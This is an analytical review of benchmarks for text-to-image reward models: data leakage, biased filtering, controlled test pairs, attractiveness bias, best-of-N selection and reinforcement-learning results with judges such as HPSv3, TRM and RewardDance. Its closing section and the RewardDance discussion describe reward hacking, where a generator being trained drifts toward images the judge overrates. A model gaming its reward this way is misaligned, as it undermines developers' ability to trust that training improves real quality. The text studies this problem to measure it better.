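A test set can look out-of-domain and still share material with the training data. In the worst case, a test pair also appears in training with its label. More often, a dataset has many pairs per prompt, as ImageReward's does, and someone splits the pairs at random. If image A is labeled better than B and B better than C in the training data, a judge that memorized those labels can infer that A beats C without learning anything about what makes an image good. Keeping all pairs for a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

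Prompts shared between the training and test sets can leak information even if the test images are new. A judge may have learned from the training labels that, for a particular prompt, people care whether the clock shows the right time. It could then apply that criterion to the test images, but it might not identify the right criterion for an unfamiliar prompt.

TRM, the checklist-writing judge, may have had this advantage on MMRB2. Bai and colleagues trained it in both stages on data from EvalMuse, a set of prompts and rated images, which also supplied the prompts for 390 of MMRB2's 1,000 text-to-image pairs. They kept the prompts in their own training and validation sets separate, but they don't report removing prompts that appear in MMRB2. MMRB2 uses only the test portions of its sources, so the prompts don't overlap if TRM's EvalMuse training data excluded the test portion. Leakage is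 possible, but nobody has shown that it happened, and it would probably be limited to prompts because MMRB2's images are newly generated.

Even a modest effect could change TRM's rank. If a leak raised TRM's accuracy on the EvalMuse pairs by 5 points, its overall accuracy would rise by 2 points, which is about the gap between TRM and GPT-4.1 when ties get half credit. Bai and colleagues could check for this by reporting TRM's accuracy separately on the 390 EvalMuse pairs and the other 610. Most prompted VLMs do about equally well on the two groups or slightly worse on EvalMuse, so a clearly higher score for TRM on EvalMuse would suggest a leak. However, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so this check would miss a small leak, and comparing the lists of prompts is more reliable.

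A judge can also influence a test set through filtering. HPSv3++ discarded a pair when both HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with the human label. This removed about 29% of the pairs labeled for looks and 34% of those labeled for the match to the prompt. HPSv3 had disagreed with the human label on all of these pairs, so removing them could only raise its score. MMRB2's filter, by contrast, ignores the human label.

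HPSv3 gets 74.5% and 73.3% on the two filtered test sets. If the filter removed the same share of test pairs as of all pairs, HPSv3 matched only about 53% and 48% of the labels in the unfiltered sets, about the same as guessing. Either HPSv3 can't rank Qwen-Image's pictures or many of the labels were close to random, and we can't tell which from the filtered scores. A version of HPSv3 that is built on a newer VLM and wasn't used for the filtering gets only 67.2% and 67.4%, although it does slightly better than the original on HPDv3. This is what we would expect if the filter favored the original.

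### A procedure for building the tests

These problems suggest doing most of the work before anyone trains a judge.

1. Record where everything came from. Each pair needs its prompt source, the name and version of each image's generator, the annotators, the exact question they answered and any filter that the pair passed through. Each judge needs a list of its training datasets.
2. Remove duplicates. Identical files are easy to find, but resized copies and reworded prompts require a similarity search. It should cover the judge's training data as well as the test set.
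3. Hold out whole generators and whole prompt sources. If a generator is meant to be new, every pair with one of its images has to leave the training data, including pairs in which the other image comes from a familiar generator. Close relatives, such as two versions of one generator, should leave together.
4. Build a separate test suite for each shift, with the other conditions as close as possible to the in-domain set. About 1,000 pairs per suite give a margin of error of 3 points either way.
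5. Report each suite on its own line and mark those that are in-domain for a given judge. A difference between two judges on a marked suite may be home advantage.

If readers also want one overall number, the average should give each suite equal weight. With K suites and accuracy $a_k$ on suite k, it is

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

Suppose a judge gets 80% on a suite of 8,000 pairs and 60% on each of two suites of 1,000. Pooling all the pairs gives 76%, which mostly reflects the large suite. The equal-weight average of the three suites is 66.7%. Its standard error is about 0.75 points, compared with 0.43 for the pooled figure, because the small suites count for more. That small loss of precision is worth accepting, because the equal-weight average doesn't depend on which suite is largest.

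Separate results for each test set are needed even when an average weights the sets equally. ImageRewardDB and MMRB2 are outside the training data of both HPSv2 and PickScore. Across the two sets, HPSv2 averages 60.2% and PickScore 60.1%, but each judge leads by about 4 points on one set. A developer who saw only the averages would think the choice between the judges didn't matter.

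## What one accuracy figure hides

HPSv2 and PickScore had almost the same average accuracy over two test sets, although each led on one. Averages can also hide differences within a single test set, because people choose between images for several reasons. One image may follow the prompt more closely (prompt adherence), look better (aesthetics) or have fewer artifacts, such as a sixth finger. Ordinary preference pairs don't separate these reasons.

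Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. Image A is sharp and has the right arrangement, while image B is blurry and has the objects reversed. People prefer A, and so does a judge that responds only to sharpness. The judge gets full credit for this pair even though it ignored the arrangement.

Two hypothetical judges evaluate 1,000 pairs of images. In half of the pairs, the images differ only in prompt adherence, and in the other half only in looks.

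| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence pairs | 90% | 50% |
| Looks pairs | 50% | 90% |
| All pairs | 70% | 70% |
| All pairs, if 80% were adherence pairs | 82% | 58% |

Judge 1 does no better than chance on looks, and Judge 2 no better than chance on adherence, but they have the same overall accuracy. That figure also depends on the mix of pairs, as the last row shows. With long, detailed prompts, the same two judges would be 24 points apart.

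### A shortcut through attractive faces

A researcher can find out what a judge responds to by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) did this with 100 photographs of faces. They used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as pale skin or bushy eyebrows. The prompt was always "a photo of a face", so no edit made a picture fit the prompt better.

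For four of the five reward models tested, the edit labeled "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations. CLIP, which has no preference training, showed no such pattern. The correlations don't completely isolate the effect of beauty because the attributes overlap. An edit toward "attractive" probably also makes a face look younger.

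Human labels seem to contain the same bias. Mannering and colleagues told 47 participants that they were ranking AI-generated faces, although half of the faces were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. They rated attractiveness after ranking, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings. But if the bias is real, a judge that shares it scores higher on ordinary preference pairs, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

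Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture separate attractiveness from adherence to the prompt more directly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a VLM rewrite ordinary captions to request flaws such as poor lighting. In one of their examples, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image with the requested flaws and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive image that lacked them. They chose the example to make their point, so it shows that the failure can be large but doesn't show how common it is.

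### One image, two prompts

Su and colleagues removed looks from the test altogether. Instead of two images for one prompt, each of their test pairs has one image and two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. The judge passes if

$$r(x, c_{\text{right}}) > r(x, c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Both sides of each pair use the same image, so its style and sharpness can't favor either answer. Su and colleagues built these pairs from existing tests of visual understanding, so they needed no new images or human labels. In one of these tests, Winoground, the captions use the same words in a different order. In another, SugarCrepe, the wrong captions add, replace or swap a detail. The other tests cover position and counting.

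The table shows the accuracy of ImageReward, HPSv3 and the VLM that Su and colleagues name as HPSv3's base. They scored each picture with the base model by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and using the probability of "yes" as the score.

| Test | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Base VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 56.8% | 66.9% | 83.4% |
| SugarCrepe, added detail | 96.1% | 79.9% | 98.3% |
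| SugarCrepe, replaced detail | 88.4% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 83.9% | 72.1% | 95.7% |
| CV-Bench, relations | 51.8% | 79.1% | 89.2% |
| WhatsUp, position | 52.0% | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| CV-Bench, counting | 55.6% | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| CountBench, counting | 63.4% | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| Average of the eight | 68.5% | 76.5% | 89.4% |
| ImageRewardDB, ordinary preference pairs | 65.1% | 66.8% | 56.6% |

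HPSv3 is 10.2 points better than its base at predicting preferences but 12.9 points worse on the visual tests. It also does worse than the older and much smaller ImageReward on all three SugarCrepe tests. These weaker results don't appear in the last row, which shows steady progress.

However, the test may exaggerate the loss of visual skill. Preference training compares images for the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. If a reward model gave every image two extra points whenever the prompt mentioned a dog, its training loss and its accuracy on ordinary pairs would stay the same, but the extra points could change its answer on a shared-image pair.

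A test with two images and two prompts can cancel this effect. Suppose image 1 matches prompt 1 and image 2 matches prompt 2. The judge passes if

$$\big[r(x_1,c_1) - r(x_2,c_1)\big] - \big[r(x_1,c_2) - r(x_2,c_2)\big] > 0$$

Each bracket compares the two images under one prompt, so any bonus for the prompt cancels out. Subtracting one bracket from the other also removes any general preference for one of the images. Here are some invented scores.

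| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Image 2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

This judge gives image 1 a higher score with the wrong prompt, so it fails the shared-image test. It passes the combined test, because (6.0 − 4.0) − (7.0 − 6.5) = 1.5, which is above zero. The judge can partly tell which image fits which prompt, even though it would choose the wrong image for prompt 2. Winoground already has two images and two captions per item, so researchers could run this test without new data.

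### One prompt, one changed detail

Another way to isolate an ability is to give the judge one prompt and two images that differ in one respect. Tang and colleagues built the 365 spatial pairs on which SpatialScore and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equal this way. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several objects in particular positions, then changed one to three of the positions. The same generator made an image from each version, and people checked the results. The judge sees only the original prompt and should prefer the image made from it. Both images share the generator's style, so their looks should give the judge little help.

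ImageReward was right on 47.9% of these pairs, PickScore on 50.9% and HPSv3 on 65.2%, compared with 89.0% for GPT-5. The two CLIP-era models are therefore near chance, as they were on the relation and position tests above. HPSv3 did better than the plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got 60.2%, but on the shared-image tests of position it scored about 10 points below its base VLM. The difference could come from an extra score for certain prompts, which would affect only the shared-image tests, or from how each team got a score from the plain VLM.

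Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, built controlled pairs for a wider range of abilities. Their benchmark has four categories:

- Alignment pairs come from existing datasets, and the better image gets an object, attribute, action, position or count right.
- Safety pairs contain a harmful image and a safer one. For some pairs, GPT-3.5 removed the most toxic words from a prompt and a generator made an image from each version. For others, an editing model covered the explicit parts of an image.
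- Quality pairs contain a normal image and a damaged copy, with a distorted hand or face, for example, or with blur.
- Bias sets show people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation or field of study, and the judge should give them all about the same score.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. Readers can use the two figures to estimate accuracy with half credit for ties.

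| Judge | Alignment | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 63% | 43% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 64% | 46% | 81% |
| ImageReward | 62% | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 98% |

All four judges are within about two points of each other on alignment, but GPT-4o is more than 20 points ahead on safety. The three reward models chose the harmful image more often than the safe one. They may still have recognized the harmful content, because a harmful image can be the better match for a harmful prompt. GPT-4o never chose the harmful image, but it declared a tie on about 65% of the safety pairs.

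The bias scores are harder to interpret because a judge that gave every image the same score would be perfectly unbiased. The highest bias score, 83.7%, went to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was close to guessing in the other three categories. The published results also contain errors. Claude 3 Opus has an alignment accuracy of 57.1% with ties counted as wrong and 55.9% with ties dropped, although dropping ties can never lower accuracy.

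These judges are from 2024 or earlier. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added composition and visualization as categories, and GPT-4o again had the highest average.

### Training on shared-image pairs

Su and colleagues also tried three standard ways to preserve visual skill when training a two-billion-parameter Qwen3 VLM on preferences from ImageRewardDB. Changing fewer parameters helped only slightly and reduced preference accuracy. Averaging the parameters of the trained and untrained models didn't help. Training the probability of "yes" directly kept most of the visual skill, but preference accuracy was about two points lower.

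What worked was adding shared-image pairs to the training data, a method they call CrossPairs. To see why, split the score into a part that depends only on the image, a(x), and a part that depends on how well the image fits the prompt, s(x, c). For an ordinary pair, the difference between the scores is

$$\big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[s(x_w, c) - s(x_l, c)\big]$$

Training can widen this difference through either bracket, and if the preferred image is also prettier, the first may be easier. With one image and two prompts, a(x) cancels and the difference is

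$$s(x, c_{\text{right}}) - s(x, c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The model can then reduce its loss only by matching images to prompts more accurately or by learning which prompts tend to be the wrong ones.

Su and colleagues made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets, and these pairs make up about 24% of the final training mix. They created the wrong prompts using rules, such as changing "left" to "right" or adding one to a count. The table compares the model before training, after training on preferences alone, and after training on the mix.

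| Training | ImageRewardDB | Visual tests | MJ-Bench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 85.4% | |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Preference and shared-image pairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The two trained models have the same accuracy on ImageRewardDB, so they would look equal on an ordinary benchmark. The MJ-Bench column is the best evidence that they differ. Each MJ-Bench pair has two generated images for one prompt, so a bonus for certain prompts can't affect the result. The mistakes in the images also differ from the simple ones used in training. Accuracy rose by about 9 points on counting, 8 on position and 7 on actions, although none of the shared-image pairs were designed to teach actions.

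The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on WhatsUp rose from 73.2% to 92.2%, but accuracy on the relations part of CV-Bench fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, even though two of the added datasets are about spatial relations. With a different VLM, SmolVLM2, the average on the visual tests fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after preference training, and the extra pairs raised it only to 73.6%.

The format of the extra data also affected accuracy. When Su and colleagues formatted the same datasets as ordinary questions and answers instead of shared-image pairs, the model scored lower on both the visual tests (82.2%) and ImageRewardDB (65.2%).

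### The same images, a different question

A researcher can also keep the images and prompt fixed and change the criterion. For each pair in DyCoBench-1K, Qian and colleagues had annotators write criteria that suited the prompt, such as how readable the text on a poster is. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The researchers deliberately included pairs where the answer depends on the criterion. For example, if one poster has more readable text and the other has a better layout, a judge that picks the same poster for both criteria will get one comparison wrong.

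HPSv3 was more accurate than GPT-5 on overall preference (73.2% of pairs compared with 65.5%), but less accurate when the question named a single criterion (51.1% compared with 58.8%).

This doesn't mean that HPSv3 can't see the differences. Qian and colleagues gave it the criterion by adding it to the prompt, a format its training probably didn't include. Suppose HPSv3 ignored the addition and kept choosing the image it preferred overall. If the winner on the criterion was the overall winner in a share m of pairs, its expected accuracy would be about

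$$0.732\,m + 0.268\,(1-m)$$

This equals 51.1% when m is about 52%, which is plausible for a benchmark that includes many reversals. HPSv3's score may therefore show only that it doesn't follow instructions.

The doubts about this benchmark's overall results apply here too. On the single-criterion questions, 15 of the 16 rival judges are exactly 1.3 points more accurate when people preferred the first image.

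### How people and VLMs weigh the parts

A judge can also agree with people overall but weigh the aspects of an image differently. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers, and then VLMs, to compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present.

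PickScore's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with people's overall ratings, and GPT-4o's had one of 0.46. People's overall ratings were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were strongly related to that one. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes had little relation to one another, while several of people's attribute ratings were linked.

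The links in the human ratings may be partly a halo effect, since one person gave all seven ratings for a pair, and someone who likes an image may rate it highly on everything. The link with objects could be weak because most of the images contained the requested objects, in which case that attribute could rarely have decided the comparison.

Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested some attributes separately. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body with either normal or impossible joint angles. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4o, 52.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for guessing. The VLMs often called normal poses impossible if the body was running or kicking a ball. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. Newer VLMs may do better, but these results show that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can still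 do little better than chance at detecting one kind of flaw.

### When both images come from one generator

A judge's overall accuracy on a benchmark can also hide how well the judge performs in the situation where developers will use it. Hu and colleagues split MMRB2's text-to-image pairs by whether both images came from the same generator.

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | Gap in points |
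|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the finer distinctions needed to compare two images from the same generator, whereas different generators also differ in capability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 70.5% overall, but GPT-5 does better on pairs from two generators and Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on pairs from one. The difference is only about nine pairs in each group, so it could easily be due to chance.

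Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare only images from one generator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Qwen3-VL-32B's lower figure is 59.1%, only 9 points above guessing, although its 71.0% would make it look like a fairly good source of rewards.

The training method that Tang and colleagues used shows why comparisons within one generator matter. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the training signal for image i is its score relative to the group:

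$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a judge likes this generator's style and gives every image two extra points, the mean also rises by two and the signals don't change. The judge's ability to recognize a good generator is therefore useless here. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small errors matter more. Images scored 5, 7 and 9 get signals of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do images scored 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03. If the scores in the second group differ only because of random error in the judge, the generator learns from that error as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

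Accuracy during training could still be higher than in the same-generator column, because MMRB2's filter removed the easiest pairs, whereas a training group can include both an obvious failure and a good image. It could also be lower if the generator's images become more alike as training continues.

### Should overall preference settle the matter?

Controlled pairs may test mistakes that rarely matter. Su and colleagues used simple rules to create the wrong prompts, and most of the images did not come from generators. Real generators make messier mistakes, such as merging two objects into one. Users also choose between whole images, not between lists of attributes. The base VLM in Su and colleagues' test was excellent at position and composition but matched only 56.6% of the preferences in ImageRewardDB. HPSv3 is the better of the two for picking an image that an ordinary user will like,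 despite what it lost in training. The human ratings collected by Parthasarathy and colleagues also support this, because the presence of the requested objects had so little relation to the overall verdict.

This is a good argument against choosing a judge by controlled tests alone, but a weaker one for relying on overall accuracy, because Su and colleagues' two trained models tied at 66.3% on ImageRewardDB but were 5.6 points apart on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs. The overall figure did not show that gap, which matters to anyone whose prompts specify counts or positions. Overall preference also includes the bias toward attractive faces, which a user who asked for an ordinary-looking person would not want.

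Benchmark makers could avoid some of the artificiality by asking annotators why they preferred an image. The pairs would still be natural, and the benchmark could report how common it is for adherence, looks or artifacts to decide a pair, and the judge's accuracy in each case. This would require larger test sets. If artifacts decided 200 of 1,000 pairs, a judge's accuracy of 70% on them would have a margin of error of more than 6 points either way.

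## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts better images

A judge's accuracy may matter differently for selecting images than for training generators. Selection does not change the generator, so even a poor judge can only choose among images the generator has already made. Training changes the generator in response to the judge's scores, which can lead it to produce images unlike any in the benchmark. The evidence that accuracy predicts better images is somewhat stronger for selection than for training, but few experiments have tested either.

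### Selecting the best of eight

Hu and colleagues tested whether judges that do well on MMRB2 also select better outputs. For each of MMRB2's four tasks, a weaker and a stronger model each produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven prompted VLMs each picked one in a knockout tournament. The text-to-image prompts came from GenAI-Bench, a compositional benchmark. In all eight combinations of task and model, the judges' MMRB2 accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the scores of the outputs they picked. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%.

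Simple statistics also predict a link. Suppose that the true quality of a generator's images for one prompt and the judge's scores for them jointly follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between the two. The judge's pairwise accuracy on those images is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

and picking the best of N images gains ρ times as much quality as a perfect judge would gain. The table gives the expected gain over a random image, in standard deviations of quality.

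| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain, best of 8 | Gain, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain. But this calculation assumes that the benchmark used the kind of images and the standard of quality that the user cares about.

Hu and colleagues' experiment supports the link but can't measure its strength, because seven judges are too few. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r based on n points comes from

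$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.8 and n = 7, the 95% confidence interval is 1.10 ± 0.98 on the Fisher z scale, which corresponds to correlations from 0.12 to 0.97. Eight high correlations are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent because they share judges. A correlation across judges of very different accuracy is also weak evidence about whether a two-point lead on MMRB2 matters.

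Another weakness is that automatic metrics graded the selected outputs. VQAScore, the usual metric for GenAI-Bench, is about 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 on MMRB2. VQAScore measures only how well an image matches its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the selected images. Human comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Kirstain and colleagues show that people prefer selected images, but they test too few judges to show whether a judge's accuracy predicts how much the images improve.

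### The best judge depends on the generator

In a larger selection test with reward models, Su and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with each of two fast generators, SD-Turbo and FLUX.1-Schnell, and had each judge pick the best. The prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects, colors, counts and positions. For each of the seven existing judges, the table shows the share of selected images that passed, with ranks in parentheses.

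| Judge | Accuracy on ImageRewardDB | SD-Turbo, best of 50 | FLUX.1-Schnell, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 62.4% (1) | 75.5% (2) |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 57.9% (6) | 71.8% (6) |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.2% (3) | 74.9% (4) |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 60.0% (5) | 71.6% (7) |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 62.0% (2) | 74.5% (5) |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 57.3% (7) | 75.7% (1) |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 61.1% (4) | 75.3% (3) |

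CLIP is the worst judge for SD-Turbo and the best for FLUX.1-Schnell. The rank correlation between the two selection columns is only 0.07, but it is 0.71 without CLIP. Some gaps, such as the 0.4 points between the top three judges for FLUX.1-Schnell, are also too small to rank judges reliably.

Accuracy on ImageRewardDB predicts the selection results poorly here, with rank correlations of 0.36 for SD-Turbo and −0.21 for FLUX.1-Schnell. The judges' average on the visual understanding tests predicts them better, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.46. All of these correlations are imprecise with seven judges, but the pattern makes sense because GenEval checks what is in the image, while ImageRewardDB records which image people preferred overall. MMRB2 may have predicted selection better in the other experiment partly because many of its labels seem to depend on how well the image matches the prompt,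 which GenAI-Bench also measures.

The gaps between judges and their ranking also depend on the number of candidates. With four images from SD-Turbo, the seven judges are within 2 points of each other and HPSv3 ranks fifth. With 50, they are spread over 5 points and HPSv3 ranks first. Some judges stop improving early. On FLUX.1-Schnell, going from 4 candidates to 50 adds 4.3 points for HPSv3 but only 1.5 for PickScore.

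A larger set of candidates is more likely to include an excellent image, but also more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. The bell-curve model above has no such outliers, so it predicts steady gains. A test with only eight candidates, like the one on MMRB2, can therefore miss differences between judges that matter when selecting from 50.

### Training with larger and larger judges

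For training, the most direct evidence comes from RewardDance. Wu and colleagues used five sizes of their judge to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. They also used a pointwise version of the judge to select among partly finished images while Seedream was generating. Human evaluators then scored the images out of 100 on how many of the key elements in 240 prompts appeared in them. The table lists these scores with the judges' accuracies on the in-domain and out-of-domain test sets.

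| Judge's parameters | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | FLUX, trained | Seedream, trained | Seedream, selection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
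| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain accuracy predicts training results better than in-domain accuracy does. The rank correlations support this for Seedream (1.0 out-of-domain, 0.9 in-domain) but not for FLUX (0.9 out-of-domain, 1.0 in-domain).

The disagreement comes entirely from the 2- and 4-billion-parameter judges, which swap places on the in-domain test. They also swap places in the FLUX results, but by only 0.2 points, which is almost certainly noise. Their 4.2-point gap on Seedream is more convincing. The perfect out-of-domain correlation is also fragile, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges differ by 0.02 percentage points on that test, or about one pair.

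A bigger problem is that parameter count predicts the Seedream results just as perfectly as out-of-domain accuracy does. All five judges come from one family, and the larger ones gave better results, possibly for reasons that neither benchmark measures, so we can't tell from these results which benchmark to trust. Separating the two explanations would require judges of the same size with different accuracies, preferably from several families.

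Extra accuracy also helped Seedream much more than FLUX. Replacing the smallest judge with the largest added 9.9 points for Seedream and 2.9 for FLUX. When the judge grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, the full Seedream model gained 3.2 points, and a version with about a fifth as many parameters gained 1.8.

How developers use a judge can matter as much as which judge they choose. RewardDance compares each new image with reference images that the generator made earlier. Seedream scored 83.6 when Wu and colleagues used the best two of 16 images as references, and 80.6 when they used the worst two. This 3-point difference is almost as large as the gain from the bigger judge, and no accuracy test would have predicted it.

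### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Su and colleagues come closer to the controlled comparison that RewardDance lacks. Their two judges, one trained with shared-image pairs and one without, are otherwise alike and have the same accuracy on ImageRewardDB. Su and colleagues used each judge to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with eight images per prompt.

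| | Preference pairs only | With shared-image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageRewardDB | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| GenEval after training | about 39% | 61.5% |
| Automatic aesthetic score after training | 6.42 | 6.42 |

With the preference-only judge, the generator got worse as training continued, falling from about 46% on GenEval at iteration 10 to 39% at iteration 50. A second generator, SANA, didn't improve with that judge but reached about 56% with the other judge. In best-of-N selection, the preference-only judge was only slightly worse, and not on every generator.

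The difference between selection and training is plausible because an error too small to matter in one choice can add up over many training updates. When a judge selects among images from a fixed generator, its blind spot affects only that choice. During training, each update makes the images the judge wrongly favors more common, so the next batch comes from a generator that has already moved in the wrong direction.

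The size of the gap may not be typical. The generator ran with only ten denoising steps and without guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt, so its images were poor to begin with and had a lot of room to improve. GenEval also measures counting and positioning, which the shared-image pairs specifically train judges on. The equal aesthetic scores suggest that the two judges would have been equally useful to someone who cared only about looks. But an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal that one of them would make the generator worse at following prompts. MJ-Bench's alignment pairs would have been a better guide, because they did separate the two judges.

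Research on text has found a similar difference between selection and training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores closely track how well reward models do in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, however, a high-scoring reward model could do much worse than expected from its score if it was built on a different base model from the model being trained. They advise developers to reuse a top reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of using the top model itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether this advice applies to image generators, which usually have a different architecture from their judges.

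### Score margins and score spread

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, however much the two images differ in quality, and it records which image scored higher but not by how much. Both the quality difference and the score difference affect selection and training.

Suppose a generator makes four images with true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 10. One judge ranks them correctly except for swapping the best two, and another ranks them correctly except for swapping the worst two. Both judges order five of the six pairs correctly, but in best-of-four selection the first picks the image of quality 3 and the second picks the image of quality 10.

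For training, the spread of a judge's scores matters even if the judge ranks the images perfectly. The two invented judges below rank four images in the same order.

| Image | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.49 |

They have the same accuracy whatever the human labels are, and both select image A. But they have different effects in reinforcement learning. The generator that best balances the reward against the drift penalty, weighted by β, makes image x with probability

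$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original generator makes each image 25% of the time and β is 0.1. Training with Judge 1 would then raise the probability of image A to 86%, while training with Judge 2 would raise it only to 29%. Judge 2 would also produce weaker updates in methods that directly use each score's distance from the average, because those distances are 20 times smaller than Judge 1's.

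*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives a language model's outputs nearly equal scores, training is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. How much the scores vary also depends on the language model being trained, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another.

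If a judge's scores are too close together on every prompt, the developer can multiply them all by a constant or lower β. That doesn't help if the scores are far apart on some prompts and close together on others. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt evens out the spread but magnifies random errors. As a compromise, Ban and colleagues subtract each prompt's average score but divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts, so a prompt whose images get similar scores has little influence on the update.

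### Does a wide spread mean a better teacher?

Wu and colleagues found that scores from RewardDance's largest judge still varied widely late in training, while scores from its smallest judges had settled into a narrow range. They conclude that larger judges are more resistant to reward hacking. A narrow range can mean that the generator has settled on one kind of high-scoring image. But a judge with more random error would also produce more varied scores, and the variation, measured over 1,000 training iterations, can include differences between prompts. The human evaluations are better evidence for the larger judges than the variation in scores is.

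Bai and colleagues compared two judges on score spread, accuracy and training results. They trained the same image editor separately with TRM, which has 9 billion parameters, and EditScore-72B, an image-editing judge with 72 billion, using the same settings. By step 300, the spread of scores among edits for the same request had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore.

| | Before training | EditScore-72B | TRM |
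|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, EditReward test set | | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| Judge's accuracy, MMRB2 editing | | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Editor's score, ImgEdit | 4.30 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| Editor's score, GEdit-Bench in English | 8.20 | 8.31 | 8.33 |
| Editor's score, GEdit-Bench in Chinese | 8.19 | 8.37 | 8.34 |

TRM was about 5 or 6 points more accurate and kept more of its spread, but the resulting editors were practically identical.

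Accuracy may still matter. Both judges improved an editor that was already strong, and both may have been accurate enough for it. Some of TRM's lead may also come from how the tests count ties. TRM's base model gets only 30.9% on MMRB2's editing pairs, far below chance, so predicted ties probably counted as wrong. TRM is still the more practical choice, since it achieves the same result at an eighth of the size.

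### When training exploits the judge

Reward hacking is the most serious reason that accuracy can fail to predict training results. A benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on images from generators that weren't optimized for that judge's scores. During training, the generator gradually shifts toward images that the judge overrates, and the benchmark may contain no such images.

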